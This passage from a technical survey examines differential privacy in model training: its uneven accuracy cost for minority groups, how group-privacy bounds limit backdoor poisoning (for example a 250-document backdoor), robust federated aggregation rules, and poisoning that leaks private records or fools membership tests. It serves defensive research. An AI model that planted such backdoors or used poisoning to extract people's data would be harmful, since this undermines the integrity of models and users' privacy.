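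*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves bounds that support this account for small networks. The error from privacy noise falls as a group's share of the data rises, so underrepresented groups lose more accuracy. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) examines methods that adjust the clipping cap during training. Setting a minimum for the cap stopped these methods from shortening minority gradients too much and raised accuracy for the class the model handled worst.

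Minority examples may also need more protection. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports an experiment on coloured digits in which researchers planted a test example and measured how easily they could detect it from the trained model. The lowest ε consistent with their results was 1.145 when the example belonged to a minority group and 0.043 when it belonged to the majority. A defence that removed easily memorised examples discarded more of the minority's data and lowered accuracy for that group.

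Differential privacy often reduces performance more for underrepresented groups, but not always. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that private image generators did worse on these groups only in some cases. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier research that blamed much of the unequal loss in performance on developers reusing settings chosen for non-private training. But that research measured how well models rank examples, so its result may not hold for accuracy.

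*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that differential privacy reduced stereotyping in tests that compared the probabilities a model gave to different sentences, but not consistently in the text models wrote or the questions they answered. If privacy spreads a model's predictions more evenly, as Ramesh and colleagues found, it could narrow the gap between a stereotyped sentence and its alternative without making the model's answers fairer. VaultGemma's published benchmarks give only overall scores, so they don't show whether some dialects or groups lost more accuracy than others.

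## How privacy helps or hinders resistance to manipulation

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model, which also limits how much harm one planted record can do. Beyond that, whether privacy helps or hinders resistance to manipulation depends largely on who adds the noise. A trusted trainer who sees the data before noise is added can often achieve some privacy and some resistance. If contributors add noise before they send anything, the noise also makes manipulators harder to recognise.

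### From one planted record to 250

A guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for several. Start with a dataset D₀ that contains no poison, and add planted records one at a time until there are k of them. Let X be the set of trained models that show the behaviour the attacker wants. Ignoring δ, each added record multiplies the chance of ending up in X by at most e^ε, so

P[A(Dₖ) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[A(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ X] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P[A(D₀) ∈ X]

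Researchers call this group privacy. It can serve as a defence because a model trained without poison almost never has the attacker's backdoor. Suppose the chance that it does is one in a million. The table shows how much 250 planted records, the number that was enough in Souly's gibberish experiments, could multiply that chance. It also shows how many planted records it would take before the guarantee no longer keeps the chance below 50%.

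| ε for one record | Largest factor for 250 records | Records before the bound reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 1,312 |
| 0.05 | 270,000 | 262 |
| 0.1 | 72 billion | 131 |
| 1 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 13 |
| 2 | 10²¹⁷ | 6 |

Once the factor passes a million, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. Covering 250 records would take an ε of about 0.05, a fortieth of VaultGemma's. The δ term also grows with group size. VaultGemma's is about one in ten billion for a single sequence, but exceeds 100% for a group of 13.

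The bound doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a given ε protects against the same number of planted records in a small corpus as in a huge one. Adding unmanipulated data helps only indirectly, by letting the trainer choose a smaller ε for the same amount of noise.

An empty guarantee doesn't mean that an attack would succeed, but the earlier estimate that about 48 sequences can match VaultGemma's training noise also suggests that its protection is weak. Souly's 250 documents would fill about 410 sequences. If each sequence produced the largest gradient that clipping allows, their combined effect could be eight or nine times that of the noise.

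A larger unit of protection strengthens the defence. If the trainer protects whole contributors and the 250 documents come from three accounts, k is 3, and with ε = 1 the factor is only 20. But the trainer has to know which account wrote each document, and an attacker who spreads the documents across 250 accounts raises k back to 250.

### Private methods that almost never fail

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem. Suppose that a private method gives a good answer on clean data except with probability β. If an adversary then changes k of the n records, the chance of a bad answer is at most about

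e^(kε) · (β + kδ)

The method is robust as long as β and δ are small enough to offset the exponential factor. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a method that fails 1% of the time still fails less than 50% of the time when three records are changed. A method that fails once in a million times stays below 50% with up to 13 changed records. To stay below 50% with 99, its failure probability must be about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

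An adversary can therefore change a share of the records on the order of log(1/β)/(εn). Withstanding a fixed percentage of corrupted records requires β to shrink exponentially as the dataset grows, and δ to be zero or exponentially small. Developers usually choose a much larger δ.

Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private methods for many basic statistical problems already have such tiny failure probabilities. A developer can't get them by running an ordinary private method many times and keeping the best answer, because every run uses some of the privacy budget. Nobody has proved a comparable result for a language model trained with DP-SGD, the standard private training method.

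The theorem can also show that privacy greatly increases the number of samples a task needs. For example, suppose the task is to test whether d measurements with bell-curve distributions are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. The number of samples needed is proportional to d without privacy or corruption, but to d² with corruption, so a private method with a small enough failure probability must also need a number proportional to d². For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, this raises the number from a thousand to a million.

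### Robust methods that a trainer can make private

*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) and *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) independently show how to turn a robust method into a private one. For each possible answer, the private method counts how many records someone would have to change to make the robust method return it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · count/2).

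For example, the seven numbers from the comparison of robust rules are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 12 and a manipulator's 60, and their median is 3.

| Answer | Records to change | Weight with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.02 |

The random choice is private because changing one record alters each count by at most one. It is accurate if moving the robust method's answer far from the truth would take many changes, since distant answers are then very unlikely to be chosen.

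Distant answers far outnumber near ones, however, and together they could outweigh the good ones. The basic version therefore needs a known limit R on the size of the answer. Hopkins and colleagues also give a version without this limit, but it needs a δ above zero and a robust method that behaves well on every dataset it accepts, including ones that no honest process would produce.

The number of changes that the robust method has to withstand grows with the number of parameters d. According to Asi and colleagues, it is

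2 · (d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / ε

where α₀ is the desired precision. Take ε = 1, a range 1,000 times the precision and a 1% chance of failure. To estimate a single number, the robust method must withstand 23 changed records. For a million parameters it must withstand about 14 million, so if it can tolerate 1% corruption, it needs about 1.4 billion records.

Asi and colleagues prove that privacy and robustness are almost the same problem when estimating a single number. The smallest possible error of a private method is within a constant factor of the smallest possible error of a method that withstands about log(n)/ε changed records. When estimating d parameters, the two errors can differ by a factor of about d.

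For some larger problems, the conversion still gives nearly the best possible result. Hopkins and colleagues show that to estimate the average of d-dimensional Gaussian data within a distance α, a private method needs about

d/α² + d/(αε) + d · log(R)/ε

samples. The first term is what accuracy alone requires. With d = 1,000, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, it is 100,000, and the two privacy terms add about 17,000. The method also withstands almost as large a share of corrupted samples as any method could at that accuracy. Here a trainer gets both protections for about a sixth more data, leaving out constants and logarithms.

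Another obstacle is that the conversion takes exponential time if done directly, because it requires a search through possible datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found much faster versions for a few problems, including estimating Gaussian averages.

Faster methods may be less accurate, though. In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the same conversion to estimate averages about which the trainer has some prior knowledge. For 100 samples per dimension and ε = 1, their formulas imply that privacy adds an error of about 0.01 for a slow method and 0.04 for a fast one. They also give evidence, based on a common conjecture about which problems are hard to compute, that no fast method can do much better when the failure probability must be tiny.

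### When contributors add their own noise

The results so far assume central privacy. Under local privacy, the noise can hide a manipulator's number. In the example of seven contributors, the honest numbers run from 1 to 12, so the manipulator's 60 is obvious. If every honest contributor first adds noise with a standard deviation of 30, their numbers will be spread over roughly −60 to 70, and a 60 will look ordinary.

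The position paper *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023, later updated) describes a possible example of privacy hindering resistance to manipulation. In an experiment on a phone keyboard that learns from its users, two malicious phones out of about 20,000 planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time. According to the paper, noise added for privacy hid the false updates. But the system also combined all updates cryptographically, so the server couldn't have inspected individual ones anyway. The paper also cites an experimental study in which such noise stopped some backdoors and left others intact.

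The theory gives a clearer answer. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, consider n contributors who each hold m records and train a model with d parameters through a server. The server follows the rules but might try to learn the contributors' secrets, so everything that a contributor sends must protect each of that contributor's records. With f manipulators, the unavoidable error is on the order of

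d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The first term is the error due to privacy alone. The second appears only when the trainer wants both privacy and resistance to manipulation, and it is f/d times the first. The third is the error due to manipulation alone, which comes from the heterogeneity G among honest contributors. The table shows the three terms for n = 1,000, f = 10, m = 10,000, ε = 1 and G = 1, without constants and logarithms.

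| Parameters d | Privacy alone | Joint cost | Manipulation alone | Joint cost as a share of the privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 100% |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.000001% |

Foundation models have far more parameters than any training run has manipulative contributors, so by this formula, combining privacy with resistance to manipulation adds negligible error. Each protection still adds error by itself, and the error from privacy can be large, quadrupling when ε is halved.

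In 2021, researchers conjectured that combining private and secure training was impractical because the batch size would have to grow with the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues reply that the earlier analysis relied on an unnecessarily strict definition of robustness.

Their proof that no method can do better concerns averages, and it holds only when ε is very small, below about 0.002 in the example. The method that attains this error works at ordinary values of ε, but the matching guarantee is for losses that curve upwards in every direction, which the losses of language models don't do.

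### The rule that keeps the joint cost small

The joint error is small only with a suitable aggregation rule. With the geometric median or a separate median for each parameter, the joint error in the known guarantees is d times as large. That is f times the error from privacy alone, or ten times in the example.

The difference comes from how noise affects the rules. If each contributor adds noise of size σ to every parameter, the total length of that noise is about σ√d, or 32,000σ for a billion parameters. Across 1,000 contributors, the spread of the noise in any one direction is about σ(1 + √(d/n)), or 1,000σ. Noise therefore harms a rule much less if the rule's error depends on the spread in one direction rather than on the total length.

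Allouah and colleagues designed such a rule and called it SMEA, for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. It works in three steps.

1. List every possible group of n − f contributors.
2. For each group, find the direction in which its vectors vary most, and measure that variation.
3. Choose the group where this largest variation is smallest, and return its average.

On the seven numbers with f = 1, SMEA drops the 60 and returns 4, the honest average. But if the manipulator sends 5 instead, that value looks like part of the main group, so SMEA drops the honest 12 and returns 2.83.

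The rule can require an enormous amount of computation. It has only seven groups to check when one of seven contributors is a manipulator, but about 17 trillion when ten of 100 are. The researchers calculate that each group can take up to d³ operations. They tested the rule on a model with 69 parameters and seven contributors.

A later rule, CAF, has nearly the same guarantee without checking every group. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of manipulators and to the cube of d, the number of parameters. For a model with 10 million parameters, that is 10²¹ operations per manipulator at each training step. For now, a developer who wants both local privacy and robustness for a large model must choose between fast rules that handle the noise badly and rules that handle it well but are too slow.

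Contributors who share secret random numbers can avoid some of the noise. For example, two contributors can agree on a random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. The server receives two disguised updates, but the number cancels out in the average. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) combines this kind of noise with robust aggregation. The method, CAFCOR, was much more accurate than local privacy and nearly as accurate as central privacy, even when malicious contributors colluded with the server. It is not yet known whether CAFCOR is the best possible method under these conditions.

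### More privacy can make an attack worse before it makes it better

The three-term bound describes error on the training data. Performance on new data also depends on the generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues showed in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (July 2026) that under attack this gap first grows and then shrinks as local privacy gets stronger.

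The explanation involves what manipulators can learn about honest contributors. In the worst case the researchers construct, the manipulators use the honest updates to work out whether a particular record is in the data, and choose their own updates accordingly. The final model depends heavily on that one record, which is a sign of poor generalisation.

Noise gives manipulators more room in this attack, because a robust rule has to accept updates as spread out as the honest ones, but it also makes it harder for them to tell whether the record is present. With weak privacy they can still tell, so the extra room matters most and the gap grows in proportion to the noise. Once privacy is strong enough that they can no longer tell, the gap eventually shrinks towards zero.

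The change happens when ε/√ln(1/δ) falls below a constant that the theory doesn't specify. For very small ε, a general result also limits the gap to (e^ε − 1 + δ) times the largest possible loss, which is about 11% of that loss when ε = 0.1. When ε = 1, the limit is 172%, which is too large to be informative.

The experiments used SMEA, which is so slow that they had to be limited to seven participants, usually with one of them malicious. Each honest participant had 200 records. The team tried nine noise levels, which correspond to ε from about 27 down to 0.1 if δ is 10⁻⁵.

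For simple classifiers trained on artificial data and on handwritten digits, the gap rose and then fell as predicted. It was clearly larger with three malicious participants than with one or two. The team also trained a small neural network to recognise photographs, which the theory doesn't cover. The pattern was similar but harder to interpret. Individual runs varied so much that the researchers had to average many of them to see the trend.

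A smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data doesn't make a model better, because a model that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on both. The error on the training data still grows with the noise. Boudou and colleagues add that the privacy budgets people use in practice usually fall in the weaker range, where more privacy makes the attack more harmful.

### Filters that reveal what they removed

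Privacy also interferes with defences used before training. If contributors send only noisy updates, the trainer can't read the underlying text, look for odd triggers or check sources. A trusted trainer can do all of this, but a differential privacy guarantee that starts at the first training step doesn't cover decisions made before then.

When training data is deduplicated, whether one record is kept can depend on whether another is present. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that an outsider who suspects someone's record is in the data can add near-copies of it, then learn from the finished model whether the filter removed them. If it did, the record was probably in the data.

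Group privacy can be used to calculate how much the guarantee weakens. Suppose that including one private record makes a filter delete N others. The two training sets then differ by N records, so the bound weakens from e^ε to e^(Nε). If ε = 2 and the filter deletes ten near-copies, the bound rises from about 7 to about 485 million. The mathematics of the private training step is still correct, but it protects records in the filtered data, and the person's record was in the unfiltered data.

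Debenedetti and colleagues describe similar attacks on filters meant to remove poisoned data. When a filter compares records with one another, as outlier detectors and methods that cluster gradients do, whether it keeps one record can depend on the others. A filter that judges each record by itself, using a classifier trained on other data, avoids this problem because removing one person's record changes at most one record in the filtered set. A developer who needs to compare records has to include the filter in the privacy calculation.

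Other parts of a system also leak private data. A tokeniser built from private text can reveal rare words in it. Some developers block a model from repeating its training text word for word, but each refusal confirms that the text was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used such a filter to recover private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model. This can work even if the model has not memorised the keys.

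### Poison that exposes other people's records

An attacker can also use poisoned data to make a model leak private training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who add a few records to the training data and later query the model about someone else's record. Adding copies of the suspected record doesn't help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the original was there. The added records have to make the model's behaviour depend more strongly on the original.

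| What the attacker wants to learn | Poison | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a given image was in the training data | 8 images (0.02%) | Detects 7% of those present | Detects 59% |
| A secret six-digit number in the text | 64 sentences | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses |

In the first test, the attacker wrongly identified only 0.1% of absent images as present. Poisoning reduced privacy most for the records that had been best protected, making typical records about as exposed as the unusual ones that models tend to memorise.

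Tramèr and colleagues also considered two organisations that train a model together and use cryptography to hide their data from each other. An organisation that supplied half of the data could poison its share and cut its error rate in identifying the other's records by a factor of eight. The cryptography worked as intended, but it didn't restrict what data either side could contribute.

Differential privacy protects against attackers who poison training data to learn whether particular records are in it, because the guarantee applies to every dataset, including a poisoned one. If two training sets differ by one private record, adding the same poison to both leaves them differing by only that record. With ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of absent records can correctly identify at most about 0.74% of those present, however much poison they add.

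With an ε as large as 8, though, the same calculation gives no limit. A developer might accept that because ordinary attacks usually reveal much less than the theory allows, but Tramèr's results suggest that poison can bring typical leakage closer to the worst case.

Newer work applies the idea to language models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* examines how poisoned examples on a chosen topic help an attacker extract proprietary data from a fine-tuned model. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies targeted extraction of training data the attacker has not seen. It also cites evidence that LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters, can lead to less unintended memorisation than fine-tuning the whole model.

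Poisoned training data can also mislead privacy checks. Membership tests estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, and developers and authors can use them to look for leaks or unauthorised copying. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) showed that poisoning can make these tests do much worse than random guessing, even when a close paraphrase counts as a match. It also found a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to poisoning. A reassuring test result is therefore weak evidence of privacy if outsiders could add to the training data.

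### A choice for a company that holds private messages

Suppose a messaging company with 10 million users wants to fine-tune a model that suggests replies. It would train a million added parameters on users' private messages. One manipulator controls 1,000 of the accounts. The company combines each account's messages into one update, limits the update's length to Δ, and protects each account with ε = 1. The table covers a single averaging step and leaves out constants.

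| Option | Length of the noise in the average | Largest shift by the 1,000 accounts | Who sees the raw messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central privacy | 0.0001Δ | 0.0001Δ | The company |
| Local privacy | 0.32Δ | 0.1Δ | Only the users |
| Leave the messages out | None | None | Nobody trains on them |

With local privacy, each user's noise is about 1,000 times (√d) as long as the update it hides. The server has to accept vectors of that length from everyone, so each manipulative account has about 1,000 times as much influence as under central privacy. A rule like SMEA could reduce the shift to roughly 0.01Δ, but the company couldn't run it with so many accounts.

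If the honest average has length 0.1Δ, the noise under local privacy is three times as long as the average the company wants to measure. The company would have to train only about 1,000 parameters to reduce the noise to a tenth of the honest average. Local privacy might therefore work for counting popular phrases, but not for fine-tuning this model. A full training run would spread the privacy budget over many steps and increase the noise under both kinds of privacy.

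Central privacy preserves general accuracy well in this example, since the noise and the manipulation together change the average by about 0.2% at most. It does little against a backdoor, because the noise in any one direction is about a ten-millionth of Δ, and 1,000 accounts pushing together are 1,000 times as strong. The company would still need to look for groups of fake accounts and test the model for planted behaviours. It should filter messages one at a time or include the filter in its privacy calculation.

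It remains unclear how much the messages would improve the model. Private fine-tuning added little new knowledge in experiments by Ramesh and colleagues. But it can still teach a model phrases that hundreds of thousands of users share.

The company should first train a model on public text and on messages from volunteers, and test it on other volunteers' messages. If the suggestions are good, it should leave the private messages out. If they lack common informal phrases, it should train on the private messages with central privacy, as long as users have agreed to let the company process them. If users don't trust the company with the raw text, leaving it out is better than using local privacy, which at this scale would add a lot of noise and still give manipulators more influence.
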